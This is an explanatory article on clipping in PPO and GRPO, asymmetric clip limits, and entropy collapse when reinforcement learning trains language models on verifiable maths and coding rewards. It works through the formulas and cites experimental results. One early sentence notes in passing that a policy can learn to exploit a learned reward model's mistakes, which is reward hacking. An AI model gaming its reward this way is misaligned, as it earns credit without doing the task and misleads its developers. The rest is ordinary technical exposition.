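# Asymmetric clipping and entropy collapse in PPO and GRPO for language models

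## What do PPO and GRPO clip, and what is entropy collapse?

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) and group relative policy optimization (GRPO) are reinforcement learning algorithms that AI developers use to train large language models on problems whose answers a program can check, chiefly mathematics and coding. The model writes several responses to each problem, a checker marks them right or wrong, and the algorithm adjusts the model so that responses like the right ones become more probable. Both algorithms contain a rule, the clip, that stops rewarding a change in a token's probability once the change passes a set limit. In many training runs, the model's responses become nearly alike within a few hundred updates, which researchers call entropy collapse. The clip may be part of the cause, and a common remedy is an asymmetric clip, which gives probabilities more room to rise than to fall.

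*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO for simulated robots and Atari games. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on a mathematical language model, introduced GRPO, which keeps PPO's clip but changes how it scores responses.

### Policy, reward and advantage

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each position it computes a number, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities:

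$$\pi_\theta(v \mid s) = \frac{\exp(z_v)}{\sum_u \exp(z_u)}$$

Here $s$ is the prompt plus everything written so far, $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$, and $\theta$ is the model's weights. The model samples the next token from this distribution. In reinforcement learning terms, $s$ is the state, the next token is the action, and the model is the policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each action in each state.

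A rollout is a response that the model samples for training. A verifiable reward scores it by a fixed rule. In *DAPO* (2025), an openly released training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, the reward is 1 if the final answer is equivalent to the reference answer and −1 if it isn't. The reward doesn't depend on the reasoning, so a rollout of several thousand tokens receives a single score. The older practice was to train a second model to grade responses, but a policy can learn to exploit that model's mistakes, and a fixed rule leaves much less to exploit.

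A raw reward is a poor training signal, because a correct answer to an easy problem is no great news. The algorithms therefore use the advantage: how much better or worse a response scored than expected. PPO gets its expectation from a value model, a separate network that typically rivals the policy in size and predicts the reward to come at each token. GRPO drops the value model. It samples a group of $G$ responses to the same problem and compares each reward $R_i$ with the rest of the group:

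$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

Every token in response $i$ then carries the same advantage, whether it was the decisive step or a comma.

Suppose the model writes 16 responses and 4 are correct. With rewards of 1 and −1, the mean is −0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.87, so each correct response gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If only 1 of the 16 is correct, it gets 3.87 and the others get −0.26 each, so a lone correct response is reinforced more strongly. If all 16 are correct or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem in that round.

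### The clipped objective

The simplest way to use an advantage is the plain policy gradient. It raises the log-probability of each token in proportion to its advantage, makes one update, and discards the data. Generating rollouts is slow, so it is tempting to make many updates on the same batch, but Schulman and colleagues found that doing this naively often led to destructively large changes in the policy. PPO guards against them by comparing the current model with the old policy, the model as it was when it produced the current batch. For a sampled token $y$ that follows the text $s$, the importance ratio is

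$$r = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid s)}$$

with the current model above the line and the old policy below it. A ratio of 1.2 means that the token is now 20% more probable, in relative terms, than when the model sampled it. The training then maximises, averaged over tokens,

$$\min\Big( r\hat{A},\;\; \text{clip}(r,\, 1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}},\, 1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})\,\hat{A} \Big)$$

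Here $\hat{A}$ is the advantage of the response that contains the token. The clip function leaves the ratio unchanged between the two limits and otherwise returns the nearer limit. PPO and the original GRPO use a single ε for both sides; *DAPO* introduced the separate $\varepsilon_{\text{low}}$ and $\varepsilon_{\text{high}}$. The usual default of 0.2 comes from small control networks rather than language models. It scored best when Schulman and colleagues compared 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 on seven simulated robotics tasks.

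The GRPO objective in *DeepSeekMath* also subtracts a penalty for drifting from a frozen reference model. Developers of reasoning models often omit this penalty because they want the model to move far from its starting point. Without it, the clip is the main part of the objective that limits how much the model changes.

What the minimum does depends on the sign of the advantage and on one of the two limits. There are four cases:

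| Advantage | Ratio | Value of the minimum | Effect on the token |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive | below $1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}}$ | $r\hat{A}$ | gradient pushes its probability up |
| positive | above $1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}}$ | $(1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})\hat{A}$, a constant | no gradient (upper clip) |
| negative | above $1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}}$ | $r\hat{A}$ | gradient pushes its probability down |
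| negative | below $1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}}$ | $(1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}})\hat{A}$, a constant | no gradient (lower clip) |

Suppose both limits are 0.2 and the advantage is 1. At a ratio of 1.3, the two candidates are 1.3 and 1.2. The minimum is 1.2, which no longer depends on the weights, so its gradient is zero. At a ratio of 0.7, the candidates are 0.7 and 0.8. The minimum is 0.7, which still depends on the weights, so the gradient remains even though the ratio is outside the range. The objective keeps this gradient by design, because the token belongs to a good response but has lost probability, perhaps through updates for other tokens, and training should be able to raise it again. With an advantage of −1, a ratio of 0.7 gives −0.8, a constant with zero gradient, while a ratio of 1.3 gives −1.3, which still has a gradient. Clipping therefore removes the gradient only when the ratio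 has left the range in the direction that improves the objective.

*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (Jin, Gao and colleagues, 2025) derives the gradient with respect to the logits. When clipping does not remove the gradient, the gradient on the sampled token's logit is $r(1-\pi)\hat{A}$, where $\pi$ is the token's current probability, and the gradient on the logit of any other token $v$ is $-r\,\pi(v)\hat{A}$. A positive advantage therefore pushes the sampled token's logit up and all other logits at that position down. When the upper clip acts, it sets all of these gradients to zero.

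Clipping does not guarantee that the ratio stays within the clip range. A token with a ratio of 1.19 still receives its full gradient, and one large step can raise the ratio to 1.4. Because all tokens share the same weights, updates from other tokens can also keep changing the ratio of a token whose own gradient is zero. The textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) likewise explains that clipping limits the incentive to move the ratio but sets no hard bound on the ratio or on the overall distance between the two policies.

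### On-policy and off-policy updates

Training proceeds in rounds. At the start of each round, the current model becomes the old policy and generates a batch of rollouts. The trainer splits the batch into mini-batches and updates the weights once for each. At the first update, the current model and the old policy are identical, so every importance ratio is exactly 1, clipping has no effect, and the gradient equals the plain policy gradient. This update is on-policy because the model learns from data it generated itself. The remaining updates are off-policy because the model has changed slightly since it generated the rollouts.

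The number of updates per round determines how often clipping can act. The *DAPO* run sampled 16 responses to each of 512 problems, for a total of 8,192, and split them into mini-batches of 512, giving 16 updates per round. Clipping has no effect on the first update, when all ratios are 1, but it can affect the other fifteen. By the last update, the model has already been updated fifteen times since it generated the responses. The ratios return to 1 at the start of each round, so the clipping limits apply only to changes within a round.

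At the other extreme, the GRPO run in *DeepSeekMath* made only one update after each round of sampling. The ratio was therefore 1 whenever the trainer computed a gradient, so the clip in the formula had no effect. An ε of 0.2 can thus lead to frequent clipping in one run and none in another.

### Token entropy and its collapse

Entropy measures how uncertain a distribution is. For the next token after text $s$ it is

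$$H(s) = -\sum_v \pi_\theta(v \mid s)\,\ln \pi_\theta(v \mid s)$$

and token entropy is the average of this quantity over the positions in the model's responses. Imagine a vocabulary of only four tokens. If the model gives them probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the entropy is about 0.17. If it gives each of them 0.25, the entropy is $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$, the highest value that four options allow. Raising $e$ to the power of the entropy turns it into an effective number of equally likely choices: about 1.2 for the peaked distribution and 4 for the flat one.

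Token entropy is an average, so a low value doesn't necessarily mean that the model is equally certain at every position. For example, if a model had four equally likely options about once every 77 tokens and was certain everywhere else, its average entropy would be 0.018, a value that occurs in real runs.

Entropy collapse is a fast fall of this average towards zero. *DAPO* reports it in initial runs with unmodified PPO and GRPO, where the responses to some problems became nearly identical. In GRPO, when all the responses to a problem reach the same answer, they earn the same reward, so their advantages are zero and the problem adds nothing to the gradient. If the shared answer is wrong, these samples provide no signal to correct it.

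In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested how general the pattern is by training 11 base models (models fresh from pretraining, with no instruction tuning) on mathematics and coding problems. The models came from four families and had 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. They trained each model for 2,400 gradient steps, with both clip limits set to 0.2 and no penalty for leaving the reference model. To compare models, they converted each one's cumulative entropy loss and accuracy gain to percentages and averaged these over the 11 runs.

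By step 200, a twelfth of the way through training, the models had lost 73% of their entropy and made 76% of their total accuracy gain. By step 800, a third of the way through, the figures were 94% and 93%.

These are shares rather than amounts, so the curve looks the same for a model that gained five points and one that gained thirty. The shared timing also doesn't show which change causes the other. A model that has learned most of what it can from a dataset would level off and grow confident at about the same time, whether or not the confidence was holding it back. Cui and colleagues make the stronger claim that models gain accuracy by using up entropy and stall when it runs out, and they support it with a formula that predicts accuracy from entropy. They acknowledge that other groups, working with different models or off-policy data, have seen entropy behave differently.

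### Pass@k and mean@k

Whether a narrow distribution is bad depends on how success is measured, and researchers measure it in two ways. Mean@k (also avg@k) is the average accuracy over $k$ samples per problem. A larger $k$ makes it less noisy but does not raise it on average. Pass@k is the share of problems that at least one of $k$ samples solves, and it rises with $k$ for any model that sometimes succeeds.

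The standard way of estimating pass@k comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). Draw $n \ge k$ samples for a problem, count the $c$ correct ones, and compute

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ picks from the $n$ samples are all wrong. With 2 correct samples out of 10 and $k = 5$, the estimate is 0.78. Plugging the observed accuracy of 0.2 into $1-(1-0.2)^5$ gives 0.67, and this shortcut is too low on average. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) stresses that the estimate also relies on the $n$ samples being independent draws from the model.

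Narrowing a model's output distribution can raise mean@64 while lowering pass@64. For example, a model with a broad distribution might attempt ten problems. On six of them, the correct answer is its most common one and appears in half of its samples. On the other four, a wrong answer dominates and the correct one appears in a tenth of the samples. The model's mean@64 is about 34%, and its pass@64 is almost 100% because even a one-in-ten answer is very likely to appear at least once in 64 samples. If the distribution then narrows until the model always gives its most common answer to each problem, it solves the first six every time and never solves the other four, so mean@64 and pass@64 are both 60%. The model is more dependable, but it has lost the four rare solutions, which further training could have reinforced.

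Something similar happens in real training. In *DeepSeekMath*, reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of the majority answer among $K$ samples but left pass@K unchanged on both mathematics benchmarks the paper examined. That run made one update per round, so clipping did not affect the result. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) makes the stronger claim that, across several model families and algorithms, trained models beat their base models at small $k$ but fall behind them at large $k$.

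Jin and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model for mathematics, on about 17,000 problems with both limits at 0.2, and varied only the number of updates per round. The accuracies below are percentages averaged over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Updates per round | Token entropy at the end of training | Mean@64 | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
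| untrained model | not given | 20.4 | 68.4 |
| 1 | 0.118 | 44.1 | 74.4 |
| 2 | 0.023 | 44.8 | 73.2 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 45.0 | 71.3 |

Going from one update to four cut the final entropy to less than a sixth, raised mean@64 by less than one point and lowered pass@64 by three points. Even the narrowest of the three models solved more of these problems in 64 tries than the untrained model, so at this $k$ the narrowing reduced the gain from training but did not reverse it. On IF-Eval, an instruction-following test outside the training material, pass@64 fell from 80.5% for the untrained model to between 70% and 73% for the trained models.

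The comparison does not isolate the effect of clipping. Doing four updates per round introduces off-policy data and therefore clipping, but it also means more training on each batch of rollouts, and either could have lowered the entropy.

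## Why does a symmetric clip hold back unlikely tokens?

*DAPO* attributes entropy collapse to the upper clip. It argues from arithmetic that a limit on the probability ratio lets a likely token gain much more probability than an unlikely one. It also claims that the limit holds back tokens the model needs for exploration. Whether that is true depends on which tokens the clip affects in real runs.

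### The arithmetic of a ratio limit

When a token has a positive advantage, the upper clip removes its gradient once its probability exceeds $(1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})\,\pi_{\text{old}}$, where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is its probability under the old policy. The token can therefore gain at most $\varepsilon_{\text{high}}\,\pi_{\text{old}}$ before its gradient stops, which is a smaller amount for a less likely token. *DAPO* compares two tokens at the default ε of 0.2. One starts at 0.01 and loses its gradient at 0.012. The other starts at 0.9 and has a nominal limit of 1.08. No probability can reach that limit, so training can raise the token to 0.999 without clipping.

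The same reasoning gives a general rule. Since a probability cannot exceed 1, the ratio cannot exceed $1/\pi_{\text{old}}$. The upper clip can act only if this maximum is above the limit:

$$\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{old}}} > 1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \pi_{\text{old}} < \frac{1}{1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}}}$$

The threshold is 0.833 for a limit of 0.2 and 0.781 for *DAPO*'s higher limit of 0.28. *DCPO* (Yang, Dou and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a different clip, gives the same threshold for a limit of 0.2.

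| Old probability | Gradient stops at (limit 0.2) | Gradient stops at (limit 0.28) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.012 | 0.0128 |
| 0.08 | 0.096 | 0.102 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.64 |
| 0.8 | 0.96 | never |
| 0.9 | never | never |

The rule applies only to the upper clip. If a token with probability 0.9 belongs to a wrong response, the lower clip still removes its gradient once its probability falls below 0.72.

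The lower limit also scales with probability. A token at 0.01 keeps its downward gradient only until it reaches 0.008, so a symmetric clip slows unlikely tokens in both directions. The two limits don't quite balance, because a token that rises to the upper limit in one round and falls to the lower limit in the next ends at 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96 of its starting probability. The two moves would cancel if the upper limit were 1.25 instead of 1.2.

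The link to entropy is that raising an unlikely token usually flattens the distribution, while raising a token that already dominates sharpens it. The upper clip can block the flattening update but not the sharpening one.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *BandPO* that no single ε can fix this. With ε = 0.2, a token with probability 0.08 may gain only 0.016, although it has room to gain 0.92. To let it gain 0.4 in one round, ε would have to be about 5, and a limit that loose would never constrain a token at 0.8. The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't show that a gain of 0.4 in one round is desirable. PPO clips updates because large changes based on one batch of data can wreck a policy.

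### How slowly an unlikely token can rise

Ratios return to 1 at the start of each round, so gains compound. After $n$ rounds at the full limit, a token's probability has grown by a factor of $(1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})^n$. Going from 0.01 to 0.5 takes a factor of 50:

$$n = \frac{\ln 50}{\ln 1.2} \approx 21.5, \qquad n = \frac{\ln 50}{\ln 1.28} \approx 15.8$$

If each round raises a token's probability by the full clip limit, a token that starts at 0.01 takes 22 rounds to reach 0.5 with a limit of 0.2, and 16 with a limit of 0.28. Most of the gain comes late. With the 0.2 limit, the token has only reached 0.074 after 11 rounds. A token that starts at 0.0001 takes 47 rounds with the lower limit and 35 with the higher one.

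These counts optimistically assume that the model samples the token in every round, in a response with a positive advantage. If 16 responses all reach the same position, the chance that at least one samples a given token of probability 0.01 there is about 15%. The same position also rarely comes back, because at 512 problems per round, a dataset of 17,000 problems takes 33 rounds to go through once. An unlikely token's probability therefore has to rise mostly through what the model learns from similar positions in other responses.

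Wang, He and colleagues (2019) made the same argument about PPO in *Trust Region-Guided Proximal Policy Optimization*, six years before *DAPO*, and proved a version of it for bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among a few actions with fixed rewards. In their simplified PPO, each update moves the sampled action's probability to its clip limit and spreads the difference evenly over the other actions. An action with probability $\pi$ is sampled with probability $\pi$ and then gains $\varepsilon\pi$, so its expected gain is $\varepsilon\pi^2$, and an action three times as likely gains nine times as much on average.

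Wang and colleagues give an example with three actions that have rewards of 1, 0.5 and −50, starting probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, and an ε of 0.2. In one step, the best action gains 0.2 × 0.04 = 0.008 on average from its own samples. The second-best action gains 0.2 × 0.36 = 0.072, half of which comes from the best action. The worst action loses 0.008, and half of that goes to the best action. The expected probability of the best action therefore falls from 0.2 to 0.176, and they calculate that after six steps it is about 0.001. When they ran this problem and another bandit problem with random starting policies, about 30% of trials got stuck on an inferior action.

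The proof's conclusion is weaker for language models. The proof assumes that every update reaches the clipping limit, so a reward of 0.5 moves the policy as far as a reward of 1. It also assumes that the other tokens lose probability evenly, but under a softmax the likely ones lose more. And one of the two factors of $\pi$ would be there without the clip, because any algorithm that learns from its own samples reinforces what it samples often.

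### Why the ratio of an unlikely token moves further

A limit only matters if training pushes tokens up to it. The gradient that Jin and colleagues derived for the logits shows which tokens get there. Suppose that training could adjust the logits at one position directly, with a small step of size $\eta$ and an initial ratio of 1. The log-probability of the sampled token $y$ would then change by about

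$$\Delta \ln \pi(y) \approx \eta \hat{A}\Big[(1-\pi(y))^2 + \sum_{v \ne y} \pi(v)^2\Big]$$

The bracket is between 0.01 and 0.02 for a token with probability 0.9, and between 0.98 and 1.96 for a token with probability 0.01, depending on how the remaining probability is spread. The same step therefore moves the log-ratio of the unlikely token roughly 50 to 200 times as far, even though both tokens gain about the same amount of probability, between 0.009 and 0.02 times $\eta\hat{A}$.

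Without a clip, one small step would add similar amounts of probability to the two tokens. The clip affects them differently because it measures the change as a ratio, and only the unlikely token's ratio moves much. A real model adjusts shared weights rather than separate logits, so these numbers are only a rough guide. However, *A Gradient Perspective on RLVR Stability and Winner Advantage Policy Optimization* (2026) reports a pattern in the same direction, with importance ratios spreading more widely at low probabilities.

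Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* that the ratio is the wrong thing to limit. In the theory behind PPO, the limit applies to how much the whole distribution changes. One measure of this is total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in all token probabilities. It also equals half the average of $|r-1|$ over tokens drawn from the old policy. The clip depends on $|r-1|$ for a single sampled token, which is a very noisy estimate of that average. If a token rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, its ratio is 100 and the clip acts, although less than 0.01 of the probability has moved. A fall from 0.99 to 0.80 moves 0.19 of the probability, but the ratio is 0.808, so the clip does nothing.

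Limiting ratios is still useful because the ratio multiplies the gradient, so a few very large ratios can dominate an update. Yang and colleagues show that large ratios also inflate the variance of estimates made from old samples. A looser limit for unlikely tokens gives up some of this protection.

### Why the limit is soft

Ratios can exceed the limit, and nothing in the objective then brings them back within it. The count of 22 rounds assumes that they never exceed it.

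In the *DAPO* run, each token contributes its own gradient to only one of the 16 updates in a round, because each response is used once. Suppose a token's response falls in the tenth mini-batch. By then, nine updates on other responses have changed the token's ratio through the shared weights. If they have raised it to 1.25, a clip at 1.2 removes the token's own gradient, but its probability has still risen by 25%. If they have raised it only to 1.1, the token contributes its full gradient, and the six remaining updates can carry the ratio past 1.2. The clip cannot prevent this, because it only removes the gradients of tokens in the current mini-batch.

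Momentum adds to the overshoot. *DAPO* uses the AdamW optimiser, which moves the weights along a running average of recent gradients. With the common averaging coefficient of 0.9, a gradient still makes about a third of its initial contribution to the average ten updates later. A token's gradient therefore keeps moving the weights after the last update that applied the clip to that token.

The upper clip is better described as removing a token's own gradient in rounds when other updates have already raised its probability past the limit. An unlikely token can rise by more than 20% in a round, so 22 rounds is not a minimum. *DAPO* doesn't report how far ratios usually exceed the limit.

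### Which tokens the clip affects

*DAPO* supports its argument with one measurement, the mean probability of upper-clipped tokens, which stays below 0.2 during training. This is the tokens' current probability, which is at least 1.2 times their old probability, so the mean old probability was below about 0.17. *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) cites the same data as showing a maximum probability of around 0.15, but *DAPO* describes a mean, and individual clipped tokens can have probabilities well above it.

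The measurement is weaker evidence than it seems. Tokens with a probability above 0.833 can't reach the upper clip, so the average excludes them, which partly explains why it is low. *DAPO* also gives no comparable figure for unclipped tokens.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *DLER*. They trained DeepSeek-R1-7B, a reasoning model, to give shorter answers by assigning zero reward to any response over a length limit. They then divided the tokens into unclipped, upper-clipped and lower-clipped groups and plotted each group's average probability and entropy.

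| Group | Average probability | Average entropy |
|---|---|---|
| unclipped | highest | lower than for upper-clipped tokens |
| upper-clipped | much lower than for unclipped tokens | consistently the highest |
| lower-clipped | much lower than for unclipped tokens | lower than for upper-clipped tokens |

Both kinds of clipping fall on unlikely tokens, as the arithmetic predicts. The entropy column is more informative because entropy describes the whole distribution at a position, not the probability of the sampled token. For example, if a distribution gives one token a probability of 0.97 and three others 0.01 each, sampling one of the three produces an unlikely token at a low-entropy position, which may be a mistake. The *DLER* data suggest that upper-clipped tokens tend instead to come from positions where the model had several plausible continuations. *Heterogeneous Adaptive Policy Optimization*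 (2025) similarly found that the upper clip often acted on high-entropy tokens, even with *DAPO*'s higher limit, while the lower clip often acted on low-entropy ones, mostly formatting and code.

Liu, Dong and colleagues also found that the most frequent upper-clipped tokens included "Wait", "Hmm" and "Alternatively", which signal a change of direction, and "thus" and "also", which continue a line of reasoning. The length penalty in their setting may have made such words more prominent, since it puts pressure on words that prolong a response.

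Other lists are more mixed. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared the 20 most frequently clipped tokens in Qwen3 models under two upper limits. At 0.2, they were mostly connectives such as "therefore", "if" and "but". Raising the limit to 0.28 made clipping much rarer and shifted it to "is", "the" and commas. Qi and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with an upper limit of 0.28 and collected the clipped tokens at step 50. "Wait", "Instead" and "Since" were among the 50 most frequent in correct responses, but so were "the", "in", digits, brackets and plus signs.

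All these lists rank tokens by how often the clip acted on them, without dividing by how often they occur. "The" could rank high because it is common, and so could "Wait" in a model that writes it constantly. Frequency doesn't explain the shift between 0.2 and 0.28 as easily, since the same common words were available under both limits. The shift suggests that many connectives had ratios between 1.2 and 1.28.

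Some clipping may come from numerical noise rather than learning. Large training systems often use one program to generate responses and another to compute gradients, and the two can give slightly different probabilities for the same token. Qi and colleagues compared two such programs running Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base with identical weights and found that the ratio between their probabilities fluctuated strongly for unlikely tokens. If a trainer computes the importance ratio from the probabilities recorded during generation, this noise alone can push an unlikely token past the clipping limit.

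### Can so few clipped tokens matter?

One objection is that clipping removes the gradient from so few tokens that it seems unlikely to reshape the whole distribution. Liu, Dong and colleagues put the share of clipped tokens at about 1%. Liu, Liu and colleagues found a rate of about 0.3% in base models, and they offer this as one reason why raising the limit did little for those models.

Clipping a small share of tokens can still matter, partly because most tokens could never reach the upper clip. In the Qwen2.5-Math-7B run by Yang and colleagues, about 95% of generated tokens had a probability above 0.9 after about 60 steps, and about 97% did after 100 steps. The model was therefore noticeably uncertain about only around one token in twenty. If a run clips 1% of its tokens and all of them are uncertain ones, the clip removes the gradient from a fifth of the uncertain tokens. This fraction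 only illustrates the scale, because the figures come from different runs and include tokens clipped at the lower bound.

With ordinary GRPO, Yang and colleagues saw the clipped share rise during training in models of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters and fall in models of 7 and 14 billion. With *DAPO*, it rose in all four. They interpret the increases late in training as a sign that the clip discards more and more of the rare tokens.

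Clipped tokens can also matter because of where they occur. In a response of 5,000 tokens, 1% is 50 tokens. If some of these are points where the model either carries on or writes "Wait" and checks its work, each one affects everything that follows. Yang and colleagues cite *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) for the claim that high-entropy tokens drive most of the gains in reasoning. They overstate the connection when they equate those tokens with low-probability ones, but the *DLER* comparison shows that upper-clipped tokens tend to have both high entropy and low probability.

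This reply is plausible, but word lists and averages can't establish it because they only show where clipping happens. They don't show that a clipped "Wait" would have led to a correct answer more often than the tokens that kept their gradients, or that losing its gradient made the model's responses more alike.

An experiment by Qi and colleagues tests this more directly because it changes the clip only for unlikely tokens. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the *DAPO* problems with a lower limit of 0.2 and an upper limit of 0.28. Most of the clipped tokens had probabilities below 0.15. When they removed both limits for tokens with an old probability below 0.1, the training reward rose substantially faster. At least for this model, the clip on unlikely tokens was therefore slowing learning, even though it affected only a small share of tokens.

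Qi and colleagues then removed one limit at a time for the same tokens, and the results support only part of *DAPO*'s argument. Removing the upper limit kept entropy high, as *DAPO* predicts, but the model learned hardly any faster. Removing the lower limit made it learn much faster at first, but then its entropy collapsed and its reward fell. Removing both made training fast and stable. They conclude that the lower limit on unlikely tokens matters more for speed than the upper one.

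The baseline already had the raised upper limit of 0.28, so removing that limit had less room to help than it would have had at 0.2. The comparison also covers only one small model and measures reward on the training problems. Even so, it helps distinguish two claims that *DAPO* combines. The upper clip on unlikely tokens does lower entropy in this run, but there is little sign that the gradients it blocks were the most useful ones for solving more problems.

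## Why does entropy fall when nothing is clipped?

Entropy falls even in runs with one update per round, where the clip never acts. In the comparison by Jin and colleagues, the token entropy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B fell from about 0.37 before training to 0.118 at the end of such a run. The leading explanation is that training on the reward narrows the model's distribution when the tokens it reinforces are mostly the ones the model already prefers. Cui and colleagues express this as a formula, building on a derivation by Liu (2025).

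### From logits to entropy

Entropy at one position depends only on the logits there, so the derivation starts by asking how entropy responds when a single logit moves. Raising the logit of token $v$ raises its probability and lowers every other token's. Under the softmax, the probability of token $u$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{\partial \pi(u)}{\partial z_v} = \pi(u)\big(\mathbf{1}[u=v]-\pi(v)\big)$$

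where $\mathbf{1}[u=v]$ is 1 if $u$ and $v$ are the same token and 0 otherwise. Substituting this into the definition of entropy and collecting terms gives

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_v} = -\pi(v)\big(\ln \pi(v) + H\big)$$

The average of $\ln\pi$ over the distribution is $-H$, so the bracket is how far a token's log-probability lies above the average. It is positive when the token's probability is above $e^{-H}$. Raising the logit of such a token lowers entropy, and raising the logit of a token with probability below $e^{-H}$ increases it.

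A training step changes all the logits at once, by amounts $\Delta z_v$. If the step is small, its effect on entropy is close to the sum of the separate effects:

$$\Delta H \approx -\sum_v \pi(v)\big(\ln\pi(v)+H\big)\,\Delta z_v = -\text{Cov}_{v\sim\pi}\big(\ln\pi(v),\,\Delta z_v\big)$$

The covariance multiplies how far each token's log-probability is from the average by how far its logit change is from the average, then averages these products, weighted by token probability. Entropy falls when the logits of likely tokens rise more than those of unlikely ones.

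This relation follows from calculus alone, so it holds for any small step in the logits, whether the reward, the clip or the optimiser caused it.

### From advantages to logits

To bring in the reward, Cui and colleagues work out how the policy gradient changes the logits. They assume a tabular policy, in which every token at every position has its own logit that training can adjust independently. By the logit gradient given earlier, one update with step size $\eta$ and a ratio of 1 changes the logit of each token $v$ by $\eta\hat{A}(\mathbf{1}[v=y]-\pi(v))$, where $y$ is the sampled token. Averaging over the tokens that the model might have sampled gives

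$$\Delta z_v = \eta\,\pi(v)\big(A(v)-\bar{A}\big)$$

where $A(v)$ is the average advantage of responses that continue with $v$, and $\bar{A}$ is the average over all continuations. In the theory, advantages average to zero at every position, so $\bar{A}$ disappears and

$$\Delta H \approx -\eta\,\text{Cov}_{v\sim\pi}\big(\ln\pi(v),\,\pi(v)A(v)\big)$$

GRPO makes advantages average to zero only over a whole group of responses, not necessarily at each token. After an unrecoverable mistake, for example, every continuation has a negative advantage, so subtracting $\bar{A}$ matters.

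Liu's derivation is for the natural policy gradient, an algorithm that measures the size of a step by how much the distribution changes instead of how much the weights change. In the tabular case this removes the factor $\pi(v)$, so $\Delta z_v = \eta A(v)$ and

$$\Delta H \approx -\eta\,\text{Cov}_{v\sim\pi}\big(\ln\pi(v),\,A(v)\big)$$

Developers rarely train language models this way because the algorithm's second-order calculations take a lot of compute. Cui and colleagues still use the simpler formula as a guide to PPO-style training, reasoning that PPO also limits changes in the distribution. They base the per-token score in Clip-Cov and KL-Cov on this formula.

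### A worked example

Take a position with three possible tokens, with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The entropy is 0.80. Suppose only the likeliest token leads to a correct answer, so the advantages are 1, −1 and −1. The average advantage is 0.4, and the deviations from it are 0.6, −1.4 and −1.4. The log-probabilities deviate from their own average by 0.445, −0.808 and −1.501. The covariance is therefore

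$$0.7(0.445)(0.6) + 0.2(-0.808)(-1.4) + 0.1(-1.501)(-1.4) \approx 0.62$$

and under the natural gradient entropy changes by about −0.62η. The two unlikely tokens account for 70% of this, because pushing down a token that is already unlikely also narrows the distribution.

The table repeats the calculation with each token in turn as the only correct one. The last column uses the plain policy gradient, after subtracting the average advantage.

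| Probability of the correct token | Entropy change, natural gradient | Entropy change, plain gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | −0.62η | −0.20η |
| 0.2 | +0.32η | +0.13η |
| 0.1 | +0.30η | +0.06η |

When advantages are the same size, rewarding the most likely token lowers entropy more than rewarding the rarest token raises it. The drop is about twice as large as the rise under the natural gradient and about three times as large under the plain gradient. The plain gradient has an extra factor of $\pi(v)$, which reflects that the model seldom samples the rare token and so seldom learns from it.

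The approximation is good for small steps. With η = 0.1, the natural gradient lowers entropy by 0.0637 in the top row, and the formula gives 0.0623.

Rewarding a rare token raises entropy only for a while. If training keeps rewarding the token that started at probability 0.1, entropy climbs from 0.80 to 0.99 as the token's probability reaches 0.37, then falls towards zero as that probability approaches 1. When one token is reliably better than the rest, successful learning ends in low entropy, whether that token started out rare or common. The average gradient doesn't favour one token over another if they are equally good, because their advantages are equal.

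### Why the likely token tends to be the right one

*STARE* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much a single sampled token changes entropy under the plain gradient. In the example above, an advantage of 1 lowers entropy by 0.14η on the 0.7 token, but raises it by 0.33η on the 0.2 token and by 0.32η on the 0.1 token. The model samples the 0.7 token most of the time, but each rare token has a larger effect when sampled. Weighted by how often the model samples each token, the three effects cancel exactly. Entropy collapse is often explained by saying that the model samples likely tokens more often, so training reinforces them more often, but this result shows that the explanation is incomplete.

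Luo and colleagues prove that, for any distribution, entropy wouldn't change on average, to first order, if every sampled token had the same advantage. The same is true of a random reward, as long as the clip stays inactive. An active clip adds its own bias, which can change entropy even when the reward is random. The reward itself can lower entropy only if likely tokens get higher advantages than unlikely ones.

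In mathematics, correct responses can be expected to be more probable per token than wrong ones, because a long solution earns the reward if it avoids errors that make the answer wrong, and those errors are often tokens that the model considers unlikely. Jin and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, before training, generally gave correct responses a higher average log-probability per token than wrong ones. Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, compared correct and wrong responses to the same questions, using 40 to 57 questions for each of 12 trained models. The wrong responses had higher average token entropy in all 12 models, and the confidence interval excluded equality in 10.

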